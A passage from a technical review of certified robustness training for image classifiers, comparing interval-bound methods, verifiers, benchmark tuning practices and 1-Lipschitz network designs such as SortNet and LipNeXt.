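They argue that this range matters more than the particular formula, because the best setting varies so much. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, they chose α = 0.004 at a radius of 2/255 and α = 0.5 at 8/255. A verifier can make up for loose interval bounds at the small radius but much less at the large one, so training has to tighten the bounds more there.

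At 2/255, they depart slightly from the definition by computing the bounds for that radius but letting the attack range over a radius of 4.2/255, to give the attack more influence. An attack outside the smaller region can have a higher loss than anything inside it, so the ordering of the losses is no longer guaranteed.

### Attacking from the middle of the network

*Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) presents TAPS, which splits the network into two parts. TAPS passes intervals for the full region through the first part, which yields a box of possible hidden values. It then runs PGD inside that box, with a separate search for each rival class, to find the point where the second part gives the worst margin over that class. The box is too large, which overstates the loss, but the attack may miss the worst point in it, which understates the loss,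 so the two errors partly cancel.

The two parts are difficult to train together because the first part of the network affects the loss only through the edges of the box, while the attack returns a point inside it. Gradient descent requires a value for how far that point would move if an edge moved, and there is no exact answer. TAPS uses a rule of thumb in which a point on an edge moves fully with it, and the influence falls to zero halfway across the box. In a box from 0 to 1, a hidden value of 0.1 moves 80 per cent as far as the lower edge does and is unaffected by the upper edge. An earlier method, COLT, had no such link and trained the network in stages, which took almost two days for four layers.

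TAPS can move between interval and attack training only one layer at a time, so it is less adjustable than the mixtures. Its variant STAPS uses SABR's small box for the first part of the network.

Mao and colleagues designed TAPS in the belief that certified training needs the most accurate possible estimate of the worst loss. On a small MNIST network, they compared several estimates with the exact answer, and the TAPS estimate was the closest by far. But a close estimate does not seem to guarantee a good network. De Palma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with different values of α and used a verifier to get a tight upper bound on the worst loss. The network with the lowest sum of ordinary loss and worst loss was often not the one whose training loss had been closest to that bound. An overestimate worked better at 2/255, and an underestimate worked better at 8/255. They could run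 the verifier on only 100 images, but theirs is the more direct test because it changes only α. The results for TAPS are consistent with theirs, since it has a lower certified accuracy than SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Why the certificate still holds

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP train on numbers that may lie below the worst loss, but this doesn't invalidate guarantees for the networks they produce, because the training loss isn't part of the proof. After training, a separate verifier proves a certificate for each test image using only the network's fixed weights, so the proof is valid however those weights were chosen. A misleading training loss can still produce a network for which few proofs succeed.

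Smaller boxes do require a better verifier. Müller and colleagues trained networks with ratios from 1 down to 0.0125 and certified each with three verifiers. At a ratio of 1, which is IBP training, certified accuracy was almost as high under plain intervals as under the best verifier. As the ratio fell, certified accuracy under plain intervals dropped quickly, even though the training had used intervals. Under MN-BaB, a complete verifier, it rose at first and fell only when the boxes became too small. Small boxes are therefore of little use to someone who can run only an interval verifier.

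### Splitting on one ReLU

MN-BaB and its rivals use branch and bound. In the small network, intervals could not rule out a margin of −0.5, because the input of the ReLU may be positive or negative. The verifier splits the problem there:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and the margin is 0.5 + x, which is at least 0.5.
- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is more than 0.5.

The margin is positive in both cases, so the proof is complete. In a larger network, the verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the cases where the bound is positive, and splits the others on another undecided ReLU. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so it is very important that training leaves few of them.

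Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the method behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2021 edition of an international competition for such tools. The two letters stand for numbers that the verifier adjusts to tighten its bounds. (This α has nothing to do with the one in MTL-IBP.)

CROWN can bound an undecided ReLU from below by the line αx for any α between 0 and 1. In the small network, the margin is then at least 0.5 + 2αx − x. Plain CROWN uses α = 0 or α = 1, and either choice gives a lower bound of −0.5. With α = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.5, which is exact.

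β makes the bounds take account of a split. In the case x ≥ 0 the margin is 0.5 + x, but CROWN takes the minimum over the whole region, including x = −1, and gets −0.5 again. α,β-CROWN subtracts βx, where β is zero or positive. Since x is not negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1 the expression becomes 0.5 for every x. Here the verifier could simply have cut the input range in half, and tuning α would have sufficed without any split. In a deep network, however, a condition on a hidden neuron does not translate into a simple range for each pixel, and tuning α alone is often not enough.

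The verifier improves α and β by gradient steps, and every permitted value gives a valid bound. It also runs well on graphics processors, unlike the linear-programming solvers that many earlier verifiers used to handle splits. On one CIFAR-10 network, a solver-based verifier examined about 1,000 cases per problem in an average of 2,368 seconds, and 36 per cent of the problems hit the one-hour limit. The new method examined about 208,000 cases per problem in an average of 118 seconds, and 3 per cent hit the limit. Wang and colleagues prove that the new method always reaches a decision if it has enough time.

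### What a time limit does

An image counts as not certified if the verifier runs out of time, so a time limit never creates a false certificate, but it lowers certified accuracy. De Palma and colleagues allowed up to 1,800 seconds per image and stopped earlier when a problem looked hopeless.

TAPS shows how strong the effect can be. Its full loss multiplies the TAPS estimate by the IBP loss, and a weight controls how much the TAPS part influences training. The table shows results on MNIST at a radius of 0.3.

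| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 97.6% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 2.3 s |
| TAPS weight 5 | 97.9% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 6.9 s |
| TAPS weight 15 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 91.6% | 42.8 s |
| TAPS weight 20 | 98.8% | 94.3% | 82.7% | 73.7 s |
| TAPS loss only | 98.5% | 94.5% | 17.5% | 817.1 s |

The last row covers only the images that the verifier processed in two days. The network in that row resists attacks about as well as the others, and a faster verifier could raise its certified accuracy without any change to its weights. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and the time limit as well as the network.

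### The original gains

These are the results that the methods' developers first reported, with standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it. The IBP row gives results for the improved version by Shi and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP (2021) | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
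| SABR (2022) | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 28.9 / 20.5 |
| TAPS (2023) | 75.1 / 61.6 | 49.8 / 35.1 | 28.3 / 20.8 |
| STAPS (2023) | 79.8 / 63.0 | 52.8 / 34.7 | 29.0 / 22.2 |
| MTL-IBP (2023) | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 |
| CC-IBP (2023) | 80.1 / 63.8 | 53.7 / 35.3 | 38.6 / 26.4 |

At 2/255, the combined methods added about ten points to both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by a few points, but certified accuracy hardly moved in two years. SortNet, a network with a special design, had already reached 40.4 per cent certified accuracy at 8/255. On the reduced ImageNet photographs, Exp-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 13.3 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for the first IBP network.

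The comparison between the combined methods is less reliable than the comparison with IBP. De Palma and colleagues chose their settings on the same images they used for the final evaluation, and say that this seems to be standard practice in the field. Yang and colleagues' notebook checker would flag it as multi-test leakage. When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR as carefully as their own methods on TinyImageNet, it did about as well, so most of the jump in the last column probably came from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, also found smaller advances after retuning the methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* add guidance from a second, adversarially trained network.

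### Better resistance to attacks, without a proof

Certified training normally gives up some resistance to actual attacks in exchange for proofs of robustness. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) asked in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* whether its training losses could improve that resistance when proofs are not the goal.

Adversarial training using PGD with many steps is slow, so developers often train on a single-step attack instead. The network may then suddenly learn to resist that one attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing, a known failure called catastrophic overfitting. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with the simplest single-step attack, this happened about halfway through a 30-pass training run at 8/255, and by the third pass at 24/255. Adding interval bounds to the loss, through MTL-IBP or Exp-IBP, prevented the collapse at both radii.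 A penalty that takes less compute also prevented it. This penalty passes a signal through the network with all the weights made positive, which roughly tracks how wide the intervals would become.

Under some conditions, interval training even beat adversarial training that used a ten-step PGD attack. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, for a seven-layer network and a long training schedule.

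| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP only | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| PGD, ten steps | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |

The difference at 16/255 is within the variation between runs, so only the improvement at 24/255 is clear. Both methods have very low accuracy at that radius, and tuning for attacks at such radii also greatly reduced standard accuracy. On a deeper network, the interval loss before training was more than ten billion times larger than on the seven-layer one, and plain IBP could not train it with the usual short schedule. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, multi-step adversarial training still performed better on every network in the study.

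## How much accuracy a certificate costs

The accuracy lost to certification is easier to measure when the networks share a design and differ only in training. Alessandro De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) makes this comparison using a seven-layer design that is standard in this field. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, which use AutoAttack for the attacks.

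| Radius and training | Standard accuracy | Empirical robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255, certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255, adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255, certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The certified figures cover only the first 500 test images because verifying adversarially trained networks is slow. The verifier had up to ten minutes per image, and for the adversarially trained network at 2/255 it usually found no proof. A missing proof does not mean that an attack exists, so that network could be robust on between about 1 and 73 per cent of the images. The range for the certified network is much narrower, from about 64 to 71 per cent.

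*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) reports a standard accuracy of 91.27 per cent for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. Adversarial training at 2/255 therefore lowers standard accuracy by about 3 points, and making the network's robustness provable lowers it by another 7. At 8/255, the two reductions are 13 and 23 points. The 91.27 per cent comes from different code, so the split between the two steps is approximate.

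Accuracy under attack falls much less than accuracy on unaltered images, by 2.6 points at the smaller radius and 4.8 at the larger. At the larger radius, 8/255, the certified network is 23 points less accurate on unaltered images but provides proofs for roughly a third of the images.

Standard accuracy falls less on TinyImageNet at 1/255, from 47.96 per cent with ordinary training to 47.18 with adversarial training and 43.78 with certified training. On ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels (ImageNet64), also at 1/255, it falls from 40.30 per cent with adversarial training to 28.17 with certified training. The 500-image sample is unreliable for ImageNet64, where the certified network scores 5.6 per cent on the first 500 images and 13.96 on all 50,000. The files may be sorted by class, in which case the sample would contain only ten of the 1,000 classes.

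### Learning from a robust teacher

The certified networks in the table (the students) learned partly by imitating the adversarially trained ones (the teachers), a technique called knowledge distillation. De Palma's method, CC-Dist, adds distillation to the CC-IBP loss, which averages the margins under attack with their interval bounds.

The student imitates the teacher's features, the 512 internal values from which the last layer computes the class scores. For each feature, CC-Dist does the following:

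1. It attacks the student and records the feature's value for the attacked image.
2. It computes an interval for the feature over the whole region.
3. It shrinks the interval towards the value under attack, using the same α as the CC-IBP loss.
4. It takes the teacher's value for the unaltered image and squares its distance from the farther end of the shrunken interval.

Suppose the teacher's value is 2.0, the student's value under attack is 1.6, and the interval is [0.6, 2.8]. With α = 0.5, the interval shrinks to [1.1, 2.2]. The end farther from the teacher's value is 1.1, so the penalty is (2.0 − 1.1)² = 0.81. The penalty would be 0.4² = 0.16 with α = 0, which uses only the student's value under attack, and 1.4² = 1.96 with α = 1, which uses the full interval. CC-Dist adds up the penalties, multiplies the sum by 5/512 and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

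The teacher has to be robust, since ordinarily trained teachers produced worse students. A more accurate teacher can still produce a worse student. On TinyImageNet, an 18-layer teacher had a standard accuracy of 50.90 per cent, almost four points higher than the seven-layer teacher's, but its student was about a point worse on both standard and certified accuracy. The larger teacher had trained for only 30 passes through the data instead of 100, so this is weak evidence against large teachers.

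De Palma trained each network six times with and without the teacher. The table gives average standard accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it, this time on the full test sets.

| Images and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 64.43 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 35.05 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31 / 26.45 | 43.86 / 27.61 |
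| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41 / 13.56 | 28.62 / 14.12 |

Of these gains, only the one in certified accuracy at 8/255 has overlapping 95 per cent confidence intervals. But the intervals cover only the variation between runs. De Palma tried several teachers and kept the one whose student did best on the evaluation images, a choice that plain CC-IBP does not involve. Some of the gain may come from this extra selection.

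### Imitating scores instead of features

In June 2026, Melis, Martínez del Rincón and Sharma proposed a simpler use of a teacher in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. Like MTL-IBP, their method, AD-CERT, uses a weighted average of an attack loss and an interval loss. It changes only the attack loss, which compares the student's class probabilities for the attacked image with the teacher's for the unaltered one.

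Suppose the teacher gives a photograph a 70 per cent chance of being a cat and 25 per cent of being a dog. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the student's probability for cat approaches 100 per cent, so training pushes the margin ever higher. AD-CERT's attack part is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities, where the margin of cat over dog is ln(0.70/0.25), or about 1.03. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with interval bounds.

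They also ran CC-Dist in their own setup. Each cell again gives standard and then certified accuracy.

| Images and radius | AD-CERT | CC-Dist, De Palma's run | CC-Dist, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 81.55 / 64.60 | 81.04 / 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 54.32 / 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 43.78 / 27.88 | 43.79 / 23.57 |

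The paper's abstract reports that imitating scores improves certified accuracy over CC-Dist by up to 5.40 points. That figure comes from the comparison at 2/255, where an AD-CERT network reached 65.20 per cent and the rerun of CC-Dist reached 59.80. De Palma's own CC-Dist network had reached 64.60, so most of the 5.40 points come from CC-Dist performing worse in the new setup. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning and a different teacher might narrow the gap.

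AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than De Palma's own figures, and its standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. Even the gain in certified accuracy is uncertain, because the two papers used different verifiers and Melis and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 seconds per image instead of 600. AD-CERT looks more like a different compromise between the two accuracies than a clear advance.

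De Palma had also tried imitating scores and found it worse than imitating features. But that version compared the teacher's margins with a mixture that included the student's interval bounds. AD-CERT doesn't use the teacher in the interval calculation, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Old methods with new settings

Differences of half a point can come from the code or the settings as easily as from the method. Mao and colleagues therefore put six certified training methods into one library, CTBench, with the same network design and verifier, and tuned them systematically. They found mistakes in published code, especially in batch normalisation, which rescales a neuron's values using statistics from the current batch. Some programs changed these statistics between the attack and the rest of the loss calculation, so one training step mixed results from two slightly different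 networks. Networks trained with the published settings also often overfitted, doing much better on training images than on new ones.

Fixing these problems narrowed the gap between the older methods and the newer one. At 2/255, IBP's certified accuracy rose from 52.85 to 55.99 per cent and MTL-IBP's from 63.24 to 64.41, so MTL-IBP's lead shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4. At 8/255, the lead shrank from about half a point to 0.13.

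CTBench also includes networks trained only against attacks. At 8/255, the best certified training method resisted attacks on 36.11 per cent of images, slightly more than the 35.93 per cent for PGD training. But that PGD result was unusually poor. Melis and colleagues reached 42.55 per cent with 30 passes of PGD training instead of CTBench's 240.

### Comparing whole curves

Every method in CTBench has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on the settings each researcher chose. The alternative is to compare Pareto fronts. A Pareto front, as Kaulen and colleagues use the term, is the set of results for which neither accuracy can be improved without lowering the other.

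Suppose a method produces three networks:

- A has 80 per cent standard and 60 per cent certified accuracy.
- B has 75 and 64 per cent.
- C has 74 and 62 per cent.

B has higher standard accuracy and higher certified accuracy than C, so C is not on the Pareto front. A and B are both on it, because A has the higher standard accuracy and B the higher certified accuracy. The choice between them depends on what the user needs.

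Kaulen and colleagues searched for the fronts of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, running 300 trials per method on each benchmark. An optimiser chose the settings for each trial by predicting from earlier results which would extend the front. Complete verification of every network would have taken far too long, so they used quick incomplete verifiers during the search. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the most promising networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

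This shortcut may have made some methods' results worse, because the search could have discarded networks that would have ranked highly under a complete verifier. On the CIFAR-10 front for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation between the quick estimates and the final certified accuracies was only 0.33 (1 would mean the same order).

The table compares earlier papers with CTBench and with one network from each new front, again as standard and then certified accuracy.

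| Method | Earlier papers | CTBench | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, 2/255** | | | |
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| **CIFAR-10, 8/255** | | | |
| IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
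| CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| **TinyImageNet, 1/255** | | | |
| IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

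The older methods had been undertuned. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of standard accuracy and four of certified accuracy over its CTBench results. Much of the improvement for IBP and CROWN-IBP came from giving the ordinary loss more weight for longer, a practice that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018 and later researchers dropped. CTBench had also missed good settings for SABR, a newer method. Its network for TinyImageNet was well below the 38.7 per cent standard accuracy and 25.9 per cent certified accuracy that De Palma and colleagues had already reached with SABR.

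At the two smaller radii, SABR tended to give the best standard accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed networks to the joint Pareto front, and the differences were small. IBP with the 2021 improvements certified as many images as the newer methods, but the newer methods classified more unaltered images correctly.

On TinyImageNet, the 2023 method MTL-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 30.7 per cent after it was retuned over 300 trials. This is higher than that of either AD-CERT or CC-Dist, two distillation methods from 2026 that were tuned much less. Nobody has yet run the distillation methods through the same search.

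### Tuning on the test images

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is usual in the field, to keep their numbers comparable with earlier ones. They also measured how much this inflates the results by repeating the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. The resulting fronts were worse than the original ones for every method at 2/255, and almost always worse at 8/255.

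Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well the networks generalise. The evaluations surely did overestimate it, but by how much is less clear. The description suggests that the networks in the second search trained on only the remaining four-fifths of the images. If so, some of the decline came from having less training data.

Luck also plays a part, because a search through hundreds of networks favours those that happened to do well. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the best networks with three random seeds, some were no longer on the front. The standard deviation between seeds reached half a point, so they treat smaller differences from earlier results as insignificant. By that standard, the progress in certified accuracy at 8/255 since 2021 is hard to distinguish from noise, and so is AD-CERT's lead over De Palma's CC-Dist results.

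### Hours of computation

SABR and MTL-IBP both run an attack and compute interval bounds, so a training step takes about three times as long as an ordinary one if the attack has a single step, and about ten times as long if it has eight. Using a teacher adds little time to each step, but the teacher has to be trained first.

Verification usually takes longer than training. For CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma trained the student in about 4.5 hours and the teacher in 40 minutes on one graphics processor, and estimates that verifying the whole test set takes 30 hours. On ImageNet64, training took 90 hours for the student and 30 hours for the teacher, and the estimate for verification is two weeks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, verification takes only about three hours because quick methods settle most images.

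Fair comparisons multiply these costs. For the four methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 877 hours on the search and 3,883 hours on complete verification, with one NVIDIA H100 processor per experiment. This adds up to more than six months on a single processor. They found that a limit of 100 seconds per image would have identified almost the same networks. It would have cut verification from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. (They describe this as more than a tenfold saving, but it is six- or sevenfold.)

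A certified network classifies an image as fast as any other network of its design, but certifying a new image can take minutes. De Palma accepts that complete verifiers are too slow for real-time use. Faster verifiers certify fewer images, especially at small radii. The original MTL-IBP network for 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 63.2 per cent with a complete verifier and 51.4 per cent with CROWN alone. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep extending time limits to certify a few more images.

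### The task, the network or the method?

How much certified training lowers standard accuracy depends partly on the task. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, CTBench's TAPS network has a certified accuracy of 98.52 per cent and a standard accuracy of 99.16 per cent, a third of a point below the 99.50 per cent from ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the loss is about 36 points with the same network design and closely related methods.

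Some images also seem to be hard for every method. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified networks could be proved robust on each of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. At a radius of 0.3, none of the six could be proved robust on 452 of the digits. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have been close to zero. These digits may be difficult, perhaps because a small change makes them ambiguous. But all six methods train with interval bounds, so a weakness of those bounds could also explain the failures.

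The verifier accounts for little of the lost accuracy at large radii. Averaged over De Palma's six CC-Dist runs at 8/255, attacks fail on 36.40 per cent of test images and the verifier proves 35.05 per cent robust, so even a perfect verifier could add only 1.35 points for these networks. The networks misclassify the remaining images, either under attack or without one. At 2/255 the gap is 6.2 points, so better verification could still help there.

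At 2/255, IBP in 2021 lowered standard accuracy by 24 points compared with ordinary training. CC-Dist lowered it by only 10 points and reached higher certified accuracy. Both used the same network design, so a better training method could have avoided more than half of the 2021 loss. At 8/255, the loss fell only from 42 points to 36. The remaining loss may be unavoidable for this design, or nobody may have found the right training method yet.

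The effect of network type is the hardest to isolate. At 8/255, SortNet had about the same standard accuracy as CC-Dist but certified about five points more, so the task itself allows at least that much more certified accuracy than CC-Dist achieved. At 2/255, however, SortNet was almost eight points behind. It also has its own training method, so neither comparison shows how much its network design contributes on its own. De Palma trained an 18-layer network with CC-Dist that reached 74.01 per cent standard and 53.63 per cent certified accuracy at 2/255. The complete verifier did not support that design, so the certified figure comes from CROWN alone.

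## Certificates from limited sensitivity and from added noise

A verifier can take several minutes to prove that an interval-trained network is robust on a single image. Two other approaches need no verifier. One is to build the network so that its scores cannot change faster than the image does. The margin between the top two scores then gives an amount by which the image can change without changing the predicted class. The other is to classify thousands of noisy copies of the image and take a vote. Both approaches usually measure changes to the image by Euclidean distance instead of per pixel.

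### Euclidean distance

The Euclidean distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to their pixel values. At a Euclidean radius of 36/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, an attacker can change one value by 36 levels if the rest stay unchanged. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values equally can move each by only 36/√3,072, or about 0.65 levels. A per-pixel radius of 2/255 rules out the 36-level change but lets every value move by two levels, which gives a Euclidean distance of about 111/255.

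A certified accuracy of 70 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 cannot be ranked against 64 per cent at 2/255 per pixel, because the two figures cover different sets of attacks and neither set contains the other.

### Reading a certificate off the margin

A function is 1-Lipschitz if the distance between two outputs never exceeds the distance between the two inputs. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz image classifier outputs a list of scores and scores the correct class 0.6 higher than the next-highest class, a margin of 0.6. The smallest change that closes this gap lowers the correct score by 0.3 and raises the other by 0.3, which moves the list of scores by √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.6/√2, or about 0.42. The scores cannot move further than the image does, so no change to the image smaller than 0.42 can alter the answer. In general, the safe radius is the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes one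 ordinary pass through the network.

Most ordinary networks also have a limit L on how much they can stretch a distance, and the safe radius is then the margin divided by (√2 × L). But nobody knows L exactly, and multiplying the limits of all the layers, which is the easy way to estimate it, usually gives a figure that is far too high. If each of ten layers could triple a distance, the product would be 59,049, and a margin of 0.6 would certify a radius of only 0.000007. A large margin is also no evidence of robustness. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows an ordinary network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a much smaller margin on the same image but a certified radius of 0.24.

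A network is 1-Lipschitz if every layer is. For layers that compute weighted sums, the usual choice is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects its input without changing any length. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) turns (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both have length 5. Scaling down an ordinary matrix would also make the layer 1-Lipschitz, but it would shrink some directions much more than others, and little of the margin would be left after many layers.

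Training must keep the weight matrices orthogonal as it updates them. Early methods added a penalty to the loss, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. Most later methods train free parameters and compute the weights from them with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, or at least one that never increases distances. In two dimensions, for example, the trained parameter could be an angle, and the formula would give the matrix that rotates by that angle.

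ReLU is also 1-Lipschitz, but it outputs zero for all negative inputs, so small changes to them are lost. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore sort neuron values in pairs, so that (2, 5) becomes (5, 2), or take absolute values. Both operations preserve the size of small changes.

The limit alone need not reduce accuracy. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant L makes it 1-Lipschitz and leaves every answer the same, but the margins shrink too. Accuracy falls when the network is also trained to have large margins under the limit, for example by penalising every margin below √2 × ε. A faint texture may separate two breeds of dog perfectly well, but if it changes the image by a distance of only 0.1, it can shift the margin by at most 0.14. The network then has to rely on coarser differences, which hardly exist between some classes.

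### SortNet and per-pixel changes

The same idea works when the limit is on how much each pixel changes. If a network is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, changing each pixel by at most ε changes each score by at most ε, so the margin falls by at most 2ε. Certifying an image at ε = 8/255 therefore requires a margin above 16/255, about 0.063.

Networks made of weighted sums are poor at this. The per-pixel limit requires the absolute values of a neuron's weights to add up to at most 1, so the neuron computes little more than a weighted average. Suppose the task is to detect whether any of 100 pixels is white (1) rather than black (0). The maximum of the pixels does this robustly up to a radius of 1/2, but their average changes by only 0.01 when one pixel turns white. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves that extra layers do not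 help. For tasks of this kind with d inputs, there are datasets on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), or 0.005 for 100 pixels, whatever function it applies to each neuron.

Their own network, SortNet, avoids this by sorting. Each neuron adds a trained offset to each input, takes absolute values, sorts the results and computes a weighted sum, with the most weight on the largest. With weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.6. Sorting is slow, so during training each neuron drops each value independently with probability 1/2 and takes the maximum of the rest, which also gives 0.6 on average in this example.

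On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent is still higher than that of the ReLU networks. Its accuracy under attack was 41.50 per cent, so few inputs can be robust without being certified. Sorting does not fully explain the result, because an earlier network by the same group, which used only the maximum and a more elaborate training strategy, had already reached 40.06 per cent.

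ReLU networks have since overtaken SortNet at 1/255. SortNet certified 18.18 per cent on TinyImageNet and 9.54 per cent on ImageNet64, about nine and five points less, respectively, than De Palma's CC-Dist. This may be because SortNet has no convolutions, which suit images well. Zhang and colleagues list adding them as an open problem.

### Billion-parameter networks

Most of the recent progress with 1-Lipschitz networks is for Euclidean distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains networks with up to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier ones had at most a few hundred million. It updates each orthogonal matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation. Computing the rotation exactly would be slow, so the method approximates it with the first few terms of a series and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

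LipNeXt also has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each direction, and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Without the shifts, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0 to 62.2 per cent.

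The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025. The last three columns give certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three Euclidean radii. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model, which works by removing noise.

| Network and parameters | Artificial images | Standard | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
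| LipNeXt, 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The artificial images improve certified accuracy more than the design does. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 108/255 by 12 points, while LipNeXt gained 3.4 points over BRONet at about the same size. Without the artificial images, the larger LipNeXt overfitted and did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. More data will not help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the training set adds only about 5 per cent to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

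On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 57.0 per cent standard accuracy and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and artificial images, had reached 52.3 and 40.7 per cent. LipNeXt's gain of 0.5 points in certified accuracy is small for a network 23 times the size. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent, well above the 14.2 per cent of the best earlier network in the comparison. The LipNeXt network trained for that radius has a standard accuracy of 41.0 per cent, 16 points below the network of the same design trained for 36/255.

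The approach excludes the standard transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers. Attention multiplies parts of the input by each other, and a product can change arbitrarily fast, just as the slope of x² keeps growing with x. Researchers have built substitutes with limited sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

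### A vote among noisy copies

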